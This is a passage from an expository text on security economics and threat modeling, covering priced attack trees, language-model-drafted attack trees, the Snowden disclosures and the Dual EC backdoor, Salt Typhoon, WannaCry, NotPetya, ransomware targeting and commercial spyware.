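Schneier expected the prices to come from painstaking research, which assumes that someone can find them. In *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information*, Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues (2018) found that this gets harder as analysts break an attack into smaller steps, not easier as analysts have often supposed. Most companies can get figures on how often criminals skim bank cards, but they may struggle to get them for skimming with one particular audio technique. Buldas and colleagues therefore let analysts enter figures higher up the tree, along with facts such as skimming being more common than physical attacks on cardholders. Their software then searches for values that fit, or nearly fit if the data conflict.

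The price of an attack also depends on the attacker. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a section of a book on securing servers, notes that its estimates assume an attacker who hires other people for each task. A skilled intruder does the work himself, so it may be better to measure his attack in hours than in dollars. An employee who already has access to the customer file doesn't need to bribe anyone. A company worried about all three attackers would need a separate set of estimates for each.

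Where data are missing, analysts rely on judgment. *strideSEA* (2025) turns low, moderate and high likelihood into probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. An attack that needs two independent steps of moderate likelihood then has a 25% chance of success. If the true probability of each step were 0.3, the chance would be 9%.

Experts also disagree with one another. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 security experts ranked the same attacks, and their rankings varied widely. Pooling the rankings gave more consistent results, but a small company may have only one analyst.

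A fixed procedure can reduce the disagreement. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of a system for payments by AI agents, gave eight people a detailed scoring method and two practice examples. Their severity bands matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 ratings. This is good evidence that people can apply the method consistently, though the ratings they agree on could still be wrong.

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) compared an expert ranking of risks to software built on language models with a large collection of real incidents and found weak overall agreement. Experts ranked prompt injection, in which attackers slip instructions into the text a model reads, first. It came twelfth in the incidents, with a plausible range from fourth to eighteenth. Misinformation came second in the incidents but thirteenth in the experts' ranking.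 Incident records have their own bias, because people may notice a false answer more easily than a hidden instruction.

These studies test rankings and severity scores. None of them compares an analyst's dollar estimate with what an attacker actually spent, which would be the most important test of a priced attack tree.

A company can at least work out which of its price guesses matter most. After the two improvements, the attacker with $60,000 can afford to get in again if logging in costs about 25% less than the company guessed. The bribe would have to cost 40% less, and the software flaw 88% less. The company should therefore check the login price first, for example by paying testers to try to get past the new hardware.

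### Trees drafted by language models

Language models can now draft attack trees quickly and may include branches that people forget. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DefenseWeaver, a system that draws trees from a detailed description of a car's components. Seven security experts drew trees for the same systems, then scored DefenseWeaver's trees and each other's. DefenseWeaver's trees scored about twice as high for novelty and only slightly higher for logic. In one case, some experts treated two cars as nearly identical and missed a debugging port that only one car had.

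The researchers then attacked four real cars and confirmed 11 of the paths that DefenseWeaver had found, which is stronger evidence than a panel's opinion. But they tested only paths that the system had rated at least moderately feasible, so the tests can't show how many practical attacks it wrongly rated as too difficult. A company that prunes its tree needs to know that number. DefenseWeaver is also the researchers' own system and is in commercial use.

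A plausible attack tree can still be of no use to a company. *SynAT* (2026) describes a program that builds attack trees from online discussions. Security analysts at Huawei reviewed 121 of these trees and rejected 19. The company already had 13 of the rejected trees, and the other six were hard to understand.

*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates attack trees directly from an application's code. For seven sample applications, the system produced an average of about 240 attack steps each, and each application cost roughly $8 and took about nine minutes. A single request to the same language model produced 87 steps. A panel of language models gave the system's trees an average score of 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is acceptable and 0.75 is good. Human experts were to check the panel's judgments, but the published scores are the panel's own.

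The system calculates each step's chance of success but doesn't estimate what an attack costs. The formula it uses depends partly on how closely the step matches a technique in a catalog of known attacks. The panel accepted only 29% of those matches, compared with 63% when the language model named the techniques directly. At $8 a tree, a company could afford to redraw its trees whenever its software changed, but it would still have to work out what the attacks cost.

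## What the Snowden disclosures changed about realistic attackers

Knowing an attack's cost doesn't help much unless the defender also knows who might pay it. Mickens assumes that most people can rule out intelligence agencies, because agencies pursue a few chosen targets. On June 6, 2013, the *Guardian* published the first of many articles based on documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had taken from the agency. The articles described agencies that collected data from nearly everyone and chose their targets afterwards.

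### What engineers had thought too expensive

Before the Snowden disclosures, engineers already knew that governments eavesdrop on companies as well as on each other. In *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations* (RFC 9446; Farrell, Badii and colleagues, 2023), a collection of four essays, Bellovin recalls that Soviet intelligence listened to the phone calls of American companies negotiating grain sales around 1972. Schneier, who helped a journalist interpret the Snowden documents in 2013, writes that security people had long assumed the NSA was doing the kinds of things the documents described, but "never really sat down and figured out the details".

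Engineers who underestimated surveillance were mainly wrong about its cost. Farzaneh Badii, a human rights expert, writes in an essay that many engineers had believed widespread, habitual surveillance was too expensive to be practical. The designers of early mobile phones had similarly misjudged the cost of copying a phone's identity.

### Collection in bulk

In *Confidentiality in the Face of Pervasive Surveillance* (RFC 7624), Barnes, Schneier and colleagues (2015) used the press reports to build a threat model for internet engineers. They began with an imaginary eavesdropper who can read all traffic at any point on its route and anything stored on machines along the way. He can share what he learns with similar attackers, but he never alters anything. Before 2013, they wrote, people outside network security would have considered the idea of such an attacker "on the border of paranoia".

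The real agencies could do more than he can:

- The NSA's XKEYSCORE system searched tens of terabytes of data a day for items such as email addresses.
- Tempora, a system run by Britain's GCHQ, appeared to have access to about 1,500 major cables passing through the UK.
- In a program called MUSCULAR, the NSA tapped cables between data centers that companies such as Google and Yahoo used.
- A project called BULLRUN worked to undermine encryption, partly by secretly changing cryptographic software on people's computers.
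- The NSA's QUANTUM system appeared to hijack web connections. The agency used it to send users of Tor, an anonymity network, to a server that took over their browsers.

The MUSCULAR taps are an example of what a threat model can miss. The NSA could collect a user's messages even if her connection to her email provider was properly encrypted, because the provider sent them unencrypted between its data centers. Data on the provider's internal network was exposed to anyone who got inside, as it was on the company networks Kindervag criticized.

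Barnes and colleagues say they based their model on published, verified attacks, but they relied on press accounts and hedged several descriptions with "appears". An error about one program would not change their main conclusion, since several programs collected data in bulk. They also saw little reason to think that only the US and UK did this. China's national internet filter used several techniques similar to QUANTUM's.

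### A standard with a possible back door

Encryption keys come from random number generators, so anyone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out a possible backdoor in Dual EC, a generator in a NIST standard. Whoever chose its published constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict its output.

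A toy version works with the same small numbers as the Diffie-Hellman key exchange described earlier:

1. The designer publishes two constants, 3 and 11. Only he knows that 11 is the remainder when 3⁷ is divided by 17.
2. A generator in someone's product has a secret internal state, say 6. It outputs the remainder of 3⁶, which is 15, then replaces its state with the remainder of 11⁶, which is 8.
3. The designer sees the output, 15, and computes the remainder of 15⁷. This is also 8, so he knows the generator's new state.
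4. He can now predict everything the generator produces, starting with the remainder of 3⁸, which is 16.

Anyone who doesn't know the secret power, 7, would have to work it out from the two constants. With numbers of realistic size, that is as impractical as finding Alice's or Bob's secret power in the key exchange. The real generator uses points on a curve and discards part of each output, so the eavesdropper has to guess the discarded part.

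The Snowden documents revealed that the NSA had tampered with a major cryptographic standard, but Bellovin notes that published reports did not name the random number generator Dual EC. He also writes that nobody who knows where its constants came from is talking. Stephen Farrell, an internet engineer, states in his essay that the generator was deliberately engineered to be vulnerable to the NSA, while Barnes and colleagues write only that this is suspected. The NSA also reportedly paid the company RSA Security, which made Dual EC the default in one of its products.

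Tampering with a standard scales very well because one change weakens every product that follows it. As Bellovin points out, the attack is useful only to someone who has also collected messages to decrypt. The tampering may also help other attackers. Juniper, a network equipment maker, used Dual EC with different constants, and Bellovin asks whether these came from the NSA or another government. Whoever chose them could have kept their own secret number.

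### Why nobody noticed

People at either end of a connection cannot detect a passive tap. A bank learns about card fraud when customers complain, but an email arrives normally even if an agency has copied it. Engineers could therefore infer almost nothing from the absence of known victims about whether anyone was listening. For this reason, Böhme and Moore's strategy of waiting fails against passive taps.

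Researchers warned publicly in 2007 that Dual EC, a random number generator standardized by NIST, might contain a backdoor. Schneier wrote that year that NIST and the NSA had some explaining to do, and Bellovin assigned his students reading on the subject. But the issue got little attention until the Snowden disclosures six years later.

Defenders can learn a lot about attackers who cause visible losses. When attackers only copy data, defenders can judge their capabilities better from what is technically possible and affordable than from past incidents. A leak like Snowden's can correct that judgment, but leaks are rare and soon out of date. Schneier noted in 2023 that most of the documents dated from 2012 or earlier, and that the NSA again had "capabilities we can only surmise".

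### Declaring surveillance an attack

In May 2014 the IETF adopted *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258; Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014). Pervasive monitoring is bulk surveillance of internet traffic without first choosing targets. The final discussion of this short document ran to more than 1,000 emails. Participants broadly agreed with its message, but some objected to making it part of the IETF's formal rules.

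Farrell and Tschofenig define an attack as behavior that subverts what the people communicating intend, without their agreement. This definition removes the attacker's motive from the threat model, though Anderson had used motive to classify attackers. A government, an advertiser and a criminal can all use the same techniques, and a protocol can't let in a well-meaning eavesdropper while keeping out the rest.

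The goal was to make pervasive monitoring "significantly more expensive or infeasible". Farrell and Tschofenig explain that mitigating an attack doesn't mean preventing it completely. A protocol can also help by forcing the attacker to act openly or by making the attack more likely to be discovered later. They asked protocol designers to consider pervasive monitoring early, because changing an architecture late takes a lot of work, and to be ready to explain how they had considered it.

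They wrote that making networks unmanageable to protect privacy would be unacceptable, and that engineers would have to find the right balance case by case. Network operators need to monitor traffic to keep their networks running, and spam filters need to read messages.

### Six attacks and what they cost

Barnes and colleagues list six capabilities and the main cost or risk of each. They mention dozens of techniques, but most fall into one of these groups:

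| Attack | What the attacker does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Passive observation | Copies data as it travels | Access to a cable, switch or radio signal |
| Passive inference | Draws conclusions from encrypted or partial data | The same access, plus processing |
| Active attack | Changes, blocks or inserts data | Access that allows sending, plus fast processing |
| Static key exfiltration | Gets a long-lived key | One contact with someone who has it |
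| Dynamic key exfiltration | Gets a new key for each session | Repeated contact, or a change to software |
| Content exfiltration | Gets stored data directly | Repeated contact and large transfers |

They count the risk of discovery as the main deterrent, because an attacker can lose access or go to jail only if someone discovers him. A network operator might notice that a tapped fiber carries a weaker signal. Active attacks are easier to notice and need hardware that can keep up with the fastest links, which carried roughly 100 billion to 1 trillion bits a second.

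The last three attacks depend on a "collaborator", which can be a person, a company or a compromised computer. A website's operator might hand over the site's key, or an intruder might steal it without the operator's knowledge. A government can often compel a company at home to cooperate but has more trouble recruiting one abroad.

The table has no prices, but it helps predict what an attacker will do when a defense blocks the easiest method. If a website doesn't use encryption, an agency can read its traffic from a tap. If one long-lived key protects all the site's traffic, the agency can get that key once and decrypt what the tap records. Modern protocols create a fresh key for each session, so stealing the long-lived key doesn't unlock past recordings. The agency then has to keep getting new keys or copy the messages from the site's servers, and each time it does, an employee or a monitoring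 program might notice.

Encryption protects much less against inference. Suppose a woman's email program sends her username unencrypted, which links her name to her internet address. An eavesdropper who then sees encrypted traffic between that address and a clinic's website can guess that the traffic is hers. Barnes and colleagues found "with some alarm" that protocol designers can do little to stop an attacker from combining traffic with other sources, such as social media.

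The model describes a very powerful but realistic adversary. It gives the attacker capabilities that governments reportedly had. It also assumes that he wants to avoid discovery, whereas a worst-case adversary would not care which of the six attacks was riskiest.

### A state can run a scalable attack

Mickens published his joke about the Mossad getting around HTTPS seven months after the first Snowden disclosures. The joke still makes sense for someone an agency has decided to pursue, but it doesn't cover an agency that reads a person's messages only because it can read everyone's for little money.

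Suppose, with invented figures, that a tap costs an agency $10 million a year and collects the unencrypted messages of 50 million people, or 20 cents per person. If everyone starts using encryption that the agency can't break, it has to get into their phones instead, at $10,000 each. The same budget then covers only 1,000 people. They will still include a government minister whose secrets are worth $1 million to the agency, but encryption protects the messages of the other 49,999,000 people, although the tap may still reveal whom they contact and when.

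Bulk collection also lets the attacker put off choosing targets. Herley's criminal has to guess in advance who is worth attacking, while an agency that collects everything can wait. Someone who doesn't interest the agency today may become a journalist or marry a diplomat in five years, and the agency can then search the data it has stored about her. She therefore can't rule herself out as a target by considering only who would want her data now.

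A reader who agrees with Mickens could reply that collecting messages isn't the same as reading them, and that most people lose nothing when an agency stores messages about their dinner plans. That is a fair reason for individuals not to spend much time on security, but a weaker reason for protocol designers to leave traffic unencrypted, because encryption by default takes none of the user's time.

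### How far encryption spread

In 2013 most of the web was unencrypted, according to Farrell's essay. The technology existed, but website operators found the necessary certificates difficult and expensive to get. In 2015 an initiative called Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates that operators could install automatically. By 2023, Bellovin reported, most web traffic was encrypted, and Google ranked unencrypted sites lower in search results.

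In 2013 most email traveled between mail servers as readable text, but by 2023 more than 90% of it was encrypted in transit. The IETF also developed ways to encrypt the lookups that turn a website's name into an address, which otherwise reveal the sites a person visits. A new version of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, encrypted more of the exchange that sets up each connection.

The disclosures probably weren't the only cause of these improvements. The IETF began work on the new version of TLS mainly because researchers had found a series of weaknesses in older ones. Badii thinks the disclosures helped engineers get past technical hesitations, such as the view that encrypting lookups was resource-intensive or unnecessary, but she doesn't credit them with every improvement.

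The email figure also covers only part of a message's journey. A provider that encrypts a message on its way to another provider can usually still read the copy on its own servers, so an agency with access to those servers doesn't need a tap. The NSA already had access to many kinds of data from service providers through its PRISM program. Bellovin likes to say that people go around strong security, not through it, but he thinks imperfect security is very useful if it raises the attacker's costs enough.

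### Whether much has changed

Schneier doesn't think much has changed. The NSA canceled a few programs, but he sees no sign that it is less aggressive about bulk or targeted surveillance, and he says nobody has restricted its legal powers. Farrell sees "significant progress" in removing readable text from the network and reducing the permanent identifiers that let others track a device.

Schneier and Farrell disagree less than this suggests. Schneier is writing about the government, and he credits technologists with doing a lot to secure the internet. In slides for a July 2023 talk, Farrell and colleagues summarize Schneier's point as little visible change in the US government's approach. Farrell is writing about protocols and what people use, but he still calls the 2023 internet "worse" because companies collect so much personal data. He thinks engineers should treat that collection as pervasive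 monitoring too.

Neither essay measures how much encryption has reduced what the agencies learn. Farrell can count encrypted connections, but only the agencies know what they can no longer read. An agency could be just as aggressive as in 2013 and still get less from its taps, or it could have made up the loss from other sources.

Schneier's claim about legal powers has become harder to judge. Newsroom America's *EPIC Releases CISA Report Confirming Critical Vulnerabilities in U.S. Telecom Networks* (December 2026) described a lawsuit over Section 702, a US law on foreign intelligence surveillance. EPIC, a privacy group, said that a court opinion recertifying the surveillance program was the only legal document allowing it to continue while Congress tried to reinstate the authority. The program was therefore still running, but on a less secure legal basis.

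### Salt Typhoon

In 2024 a Chinese government-backed group that Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon was found inside American telephone companies' networks. It breached at least nine US providers, including some of the systems used for court-authorized wiretaps, according to Defense One (2025). US officials alleged that it stole audio from phone calls and many call records, according to CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*. ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* cites a White House official who said the group had recorded calls by "very senior" American political figures. It also cites an advisory in which the FBI called the campaign "indiscriminate" and counted victims in more than 80 countries.

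The campaign supports the prediction that other governments would do what the NSA and GCHQ had done. It also combined targeted and indiscriminate attacks, which Mickens's division separates. The attackers recorded the calls of people any foreign intelligence service would want to hear, but a person's call records could be stolen even if nobody in China was interested in them.

Barnes and colleagues would call the phone companies unwitting collaborators. An ordinary phone call passes through the company's network in a form the company can listen to, so the intruders did not need to tap a cable. The encryption that spread across the web after 2013 did not protect these calls. An app with end-to-end encryption, where only the two phones have the keys, would have prevented an intruder at the phone company from listening to a call, but it would not have helped an official whose phone was itself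 infected.

Phone companies built wiretap systems so that police with a court order could listen, and a foreign government got into some of them. This also supports Farrell and Tschofenig's argument about motive.

The phone companies could defend themselves to some extent. T-Mobile largely avoided a widespread breach by detecting the intruders early, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). Its head of cybersecurity and three colleagues had spent months looking for suspicious activity. When they found the compromised machine in a data center in Bellevue, Washington, they cut its cable.

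In June 2022, a report commissioned by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also warned defenders of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's phone networks. It said few people yet understood that attackers could easily compromise these networks from anywhere in the world. CISA withheld the report for four years, and it became public in November 2026 after EPIC sued for it.

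Senator Ron Wyden argued that earlier publication would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the intrusions. That is uncertain, because the report covers weaknesses in the protocols that phone companies use to connect calls with one another, and fixing those might not have kept out an intruder who broke into a company's own computers. CISA's spokeswoman had played the report down, telling Nextgov/FCW that it was based on vulnerabilities dating back to the mid-1990s (*Dem lawmakers renew calls for release of delayed telecom security report*, 2025). But if companies have left a weakness open for three decades, attackers have had a long time to learn how to use it.

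The threat remained in 2026. ITPro reported that Salt Typhoon was believed to have reached the email systems of congressional committee staff, although it was unclear whether the group had read their messages. In November 2025, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission had announced plans for a vote on rolling back some of the security rules introduced for phone companies after the intrusions.

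## When being harder to attack than others stops protecting

Criminals may target people who don't interest spies, but they have many other potential victims. In a short blog post, *Advanced Persistent Threat (APT)*, Schneier (2011) explained that relative security, or being harder to attack than others, is enough against a criminal who wants a thousand credit card numbers and doesn't care whose they are. Against an attacker who wants a particular victim, only absolute security counts, because he won't accept a substitute.

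### Ten victims out of a thousand

Suppose 1,000 companies each hold data worth $5,000 to a criminal. The weakest would cost him $10 to break into, the next $20, and so on up to $10,000 for the strongest. He can tell which ones are weak, and he has time for ten attacks a year, so he attacks the ten weakest.

The other 990 are safe from him because of their rank, though some are barely more secure than his victims. Breaking into the eleventh-weakest company would cost $110 and bring in $5,000, so he leaves it alone only because he is busy.

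If the weakest company improves enough to leave the bottom ten, the eleventh-weakest takes its place. The improvement protects the company that paid for it, but there are still ten victims, an effect called displacement. If every company doubles the cost of breaking in, the same ten remain the weakest, and the criminal attacks them again because none of them costs more than $200. A general improvement helps only if it makes attacks unprofitable. If every company added $5,000 to the cost, even the weakest would cost $5,010 to break into, and the criminal would have no reason to attack anyone.

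Now suppose automation lets him make 1,000 attacks a year. (A hundred criminals dividing the companies among themselves would have the same effect, and AI might too.) He breaks into the 499 companies that cost less than $5,000 to attack. Rank no longer protects anyone. The other 501 are safe because attacking them doesn't pay, and they would be just as safe if every other company had better security than they do. If automation also halved the cost of each attack, 999 companies would be worth attacking.

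| Situation | Companies attacked | What protects the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attacks a year | The 10 weakest | Rank |
| The weakest company improves | 10, including a new one | Rank |
| Every company doubles the cost | The same 10 | Rank |
| Every company adds $5,000 to the cost | None | Cost |
| 1,000 attacks a year | 499 | Cost |
| 1,000 attacks a year at half the cost | 999 | Cost |

Schneier wrote that relative security works for those who are more secure than "almost everyone else". In the first row, a company needs much less, since it only has to be more secure than ten others. But if the criminal could make 400 attacks, the company would have to be more secure than 400 others. A company can't observe how many attacks criminals can make, and that number can rise while its own security stays the same.

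Being more secure than others also helps only if the attacker would accept those others as substitutes. In *Lessons from the Sony Hack* (2014), Schneier thought that the criminals who broke into the retailer Home Depot for its large database of credit cards would have been satisfied with any large retailer, and would have moved on if Home Depot had been better protected. If only a dozen companies hold databases of the size a criminal wants, and he can attack ten of them, it doesn't help one of those companies to be more secure than thousands of corner shops.

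### When the attacker wants one company

Suppose a rival would pay $50,000 for the product plans of one of the 1,000 companies, and breaking into that company costs $9,000. Only 100 companies are more secure, but the rival attacks anyway because he doesn't want anyone else's plans. He would still attack if the company raised the cost to $20,000, but would give up at $60,000. Absolute security can therefore be imperfect, as long as an attack costs more than this attacker is willing to pay or requires more skill than he has.

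Some attackers have so much skill and money that no company can keep them out. Schneier wrote his 2014 essay after a group had broken into Sony Pictures and begun publishing details of unreleased films, executives' emails and employees' personnel files. The FBI said it had evidence that North Korea was responsible. According to Schneier, people who test networks by imitating determined, expert attackers know that such attackers always get in. He still thought Sony could have done much better, because it had left a lot of information exposed and was slow to notice the intruders.

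Schneier felt sorriest for ordinary Sony employees who had used company email to discuss their health or love lives. Even an employee who correctly concluded that no government cared about her would have had her messages exposed, because they were on Sony's network and a government apparently did care about Sony.

### WannaCry and a leaked government tool

On May 12, 2017, ransomware called WannaCry began locking files around the world and demanding payment. The NSA had found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a hacking tool, known as EternalBlue, to exploit it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained and published the tool, according to Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017). Anyone who could use it then had, for free, a capability that only a state-level attacker had possessed. A company that had priced such an attack at $500,000 on its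 attack tree would have had to cut that figure to almost nothing.

WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, on how the attack affected the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The US Treasury later put the total at about 300,000 computers in at least 150 countries, as reported in Dawn's *US imposes sanctions on North Korean hacking groups blamed for global attacks*.

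WannaCry did not specifically target the NHS, but it locked staff out of devices at 34 of the 236 trusts that run England's hospitals. Another 46 trusts reported disruption but were not counted as infected. Some had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution, and staff had to use pen and paper. The attack also infected 595 general practices. NHS England estimated that the disruption led to more than 19,000 canceled appointments, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

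WannaCry spread by itself, so its makers didn't have to choose ten victims or find the weakest. This case is close to the table's row for 1,000 attacks a year. A computer's risk depended on whether it was exposed, so an exposed hospital gained no protection from having better security than the hospital in the next town.

Timing also mattered, because a security researcher activated a "kill switch" on the first evening that stopped WannaCry from locking more devices. Of the 34 trusts WannaCry locked out, 29 were in two NHS regions. NHS England believes those regions suffered more because WannaCry reached them earlier in the day. Some trusts elsewhere may have been equally vulnerable but infected too late to be locked out.

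However, absolute security against this attack took no extraordinary skill, although updating thousands of machines in a working hospital is harder than updating one laptop. On March 14, about two months before the attack, Microsoft had released an update that fixed the flaw, according to its *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017). Every infected NHS organization had computers that lacked the update or ran a version of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported, though most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which it still supported. The National Audit Office adds that managing internet-facing firewalls would have protected even organizations that hadn't updated. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

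These facts support part of Mickens's advice, since basic precautions would have worked against a tool built by an intelligence agency. But they undermine his reason for thinking that most people can ignore such agencies, because the NSA's tool could harm hospitals whether or not the NSA was interested in them. In December 2017, the White House blamed North Korea for the attack, according to Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’ for the WannaCry Cyber Attack* (2017). If that is right, two governments helped close hospital departments that neither had targeted.

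The losses were also out of proportion to what the attackers gained. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* estimated that WannaCry cost the NHS £92 million, including £19 million in lost patient care and £73 million in computer support. It called the figures approximate because nobody had collected cost data systematically. Officials told the National Audit Office that no NHS organization had paid the ransom. Herley's profit condition limits how long a criminal can keep attacking, but not how much a victim can lose in the meantime.

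### NotPetya and the companies nobody aimed at

Six weeks later, on June 27, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. In *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, the UK Foreign Office blamed the Russian military and said the main targets were Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors. It said the malware spread to other European and Russian businesses because of its "indiscriminate design".

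NotPetya got into companies through a backdoor in MeDoc, accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review*. A foreign company with an office in Ukraine could therefore be exposed by an ordinary choice of accounting software. The Council leaves open whether Russia meant to hit only Ukrainian businesses, so some of the foreign damage may have been intentional.

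Several large companies and public authorities published figures:

- The Danish shipping company Maersk expected to lose up to $300 million, and its terminal systems took two weeks to fix, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017).
- Merck, the American drug maker, reported that the attack cost it $260 million in sales in 2017 and another $150 million in 2018.
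- Heritage Valley, a health system in Pennsylvania with two hospitals, lost its most important clinical systems for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month. This comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), which announced charges against six officers of Russian military intelligence.

The Justice Department said that three victims, Heritage Valley, a FedEx subsidiary and a large American drug manufacturer, together lost nearly $1 billion. The charges against the officers are unproven, but the losses don't depend on a conviction.

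Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the security company ESET estimated that 80% of NotPetya's damage was in Ukraine. Public tallies of losses can understate Ukraine's share, because multinationals have to report a bad quarter to their investors and small firms in Kyiv don't. The Council on Foreign Relations cites $1.2 billion in losses among companies that reported them, and says the real cost was probably much higher, particularly in countries bordering Russia.

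The "assume breach" rule would have led Maersk to ask what could reach its port terminals from an accounting program in one country. Maersk would have gained little by asking instead whether Russian military intelligence wanted to attack a shipping company.

### Attacks through a supplier

MeDoc also shows how an attack through a supplier can cancel out differences in its customers' security. Suppose all 1,000 companies in the model use the same accounting program, and breaking into its maker costs $50,000. An attacker who does this can reach every company for $50 each, including the strongest, which would have cost $10,000 to attack directly.

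An attacker may also compromise a supplier to reach just one of its customers. A bank might cost $1 million to attack directly, but only $50,000 to attack through an accounting program that it and 999 other customers use. If the attacker goes through the program, the other 999 also get a backdoor on their computers because they share a supplier with the bank.

Customers often can't tell which kind of attacker they face. In March 2011, RSA Security disclosed that intruders had stolen information about SecurID, its hardware tokens for proving a user's identity at login. Bruce Schneier saw two likely explanations. Either a sophisticated organization wanted the information for a specific purpose, in which case most customers would never see it used, or criminals had taken it and would sell it. He couldn't recommend anything to customers without knowing exactly what the intruders had stolen. If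 the theft had compromised the tokens, customers would have to replace them, because they couldn't be updated.

A small company can't inspect its accounting software for backdoors, and changing suppliers may only replace one unknown risk with another. But the company can limit what the software can access, just as it would limit what a stolen login can access.

### Ransomware groups start choosing

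WannaCry attacked a hospital the same way it attacked a student's laptop. In the years that followed, many ransomware groups switched from infecting as many computers as possible and asking each owner for a small ransom to breaking into chosen companies. They worked out what each company could pay and locked the systems it needed most. Many also copied the company's data and threatened to publish it, so even a company with good backups still had a reason to pay.

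Invented figures show why attacking companies was attractive. A mass campaign that infects 100,000 computers and gets $300 from 1% of their owners brings in $300,000. A group that attacks companies might spend $20,000 on each and get one in five to pay $1 million, for an average profit of $180,000 per company. Attacking two companies would therefore earn more on average than the mass campaign, though results would vary a lot from one pair to the next.

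Ransomware also avoids a difficulty that limited the criminals Herley described, who had to turn stolen access into money. A dental practice's appointment book has almost no resale value, but the practice may pay a lot to regain access to it. This makes many more organizations worth attacking than if criminals could only sell what they stole. A company that asks who else would want its data may overlook that it would be the most willing to pay for it.

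The groups sometimes choose their victims after another criminal has found a way in. That criminal may collect stolen passwords or scan the internet for a known flaw, then sell access to a list of companies to a group that looks for those able to pay. This resembles the Nigerian scam, in which scammers use cheap mass email to find the few people worth their time. Relative security helps at the first stage, because a company that has installed its updates may never get onto the list. Once it is on the list, its ability to pay matters more than how its security compares with that of its neighbors.

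An attack on a single company can be very costly. In June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. Public estimates put the impact at £32.7 million, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025). That is more than a third of the estimated cost of WannaCry to the whole NHS, although the two estimates may not count the same things. Because the attack hit a supplier, the hospitals could not have prevented it by updating their own computers.

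### How many intrusions are targeted

Analysts have no settled figure for what share of intrusions in 2025 and 2026 were targeted rather than opportunistic, partly because ransomware groups often do both. Suppose 70 of 100 intrusions began with a mass attack and 30 with an attack on a chosen victim, and that in 40 of the 70 the intruders then picked out the company for extortion. An analyst would report that 30% were targeted if they classified intrusions by how they began, but 70% if they classified them by whether the attackers ever chose the victim.

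The result also depends on what the analyst counts. NotPetya could count as one targeted attack on Ukraine, or as thousands of intrusions into companies that mostly weren't targets. Counting financial losses would give yet another result, since a few victims lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Investigators often can't establish what the attacker wanted, either. A commenter on Schneier's 2011 post pointed out that a skilled attacker will try simple methods first, partly because they hide who he is and how serious he is. A targeted intrusion that begins with a common phishing email may therefore look opportunistic. Bellovin had noticed that companies tend to make the opposite mistake and blame a sophisticated enemy. The motive can also be misread at first. NotPetya looked like a crime for profit, and the British and American governments didn't publicly blame the Russian military until February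 2018, almost eight months after the attack.

Even simpler counts are incomplete. The National Audit Office found 21 trusts whose systems had tried to contact WannaCry's web domain but had not been locked. These trusts may have been infected after the kill switch was activated, or their security staff may have been investigating. NHS England didn't know which explanation applied to which trust. In October 2025 the British government still had no figure for the total economic impact of cyber incidents on the NHS.

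A company can learn more from how intruders got in than from estimates of what they wanted. If many intrusions begin with stolen passwords or missing updates, protecting passwords and installing updates will help against both targeted and opportunistic attackers. The percentage of attacks that are targeted would be most useful to a company deciding whether to pay for much stronger defenses, but an average across all companies can't settle that decision for a company whose data a particular attacker wants.

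## What helps people who do face capable attackers

Some people know, or have good reason to suspect, that a particular attacker wants their data. These at-risk users have work, identities or relationships that make a capable or determined attacker likely. If partial defense against such an attacker is futile, as Mickens joked and Green denied, it should fail most clearly for them. A journalist may face a government that buys spyware, while a woman leaving an abusive marriage may face a husband who has no unusual skills but knows her passwords and bought her phone. Some measures that protect the journalist are useless or even dangerous for the woman.

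### What commercial spyware does

Once Pegasus is running on a phone, its operator can read messages (even end-to-end encrypted ones), track the phone's location and listen through the microphone. The hard part is getting it onto the phone. Zero-click attacks need no action by the owner, while other attacks need the owner to open a link or accept a file.

Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reports with high confidence that someone used Pegasus in 2026 to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student movement. Apple sent a warning to Rade Bajić, who had investigated official corruption as a prosecutor. The warning is strong evidence that someone targeted him, but not that the attack succeeded. Amnesty International also examines phones for spyware and has documented many infections.

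We can't tell from these cases how common infection is, because researchers mostly examine phones whose owners already suspect something. Apple's warnings at least show how widely the attackers operate. According to TechSpot's *Apple is warning iPhone users in 110 countries about mercenary spyware* (2026), the researcher Costin Raiu reported a new round of attacks on October 30, unrelated to the previous one.

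Criminals now use spyware once reserved for governments. AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026) cites a security report in which criminal attacks made up most of the detections of this spyware. Governments could still be attacking as much as before, because a criminal who attacks thousands of people will show up in more detections than an agency that attacks ten.

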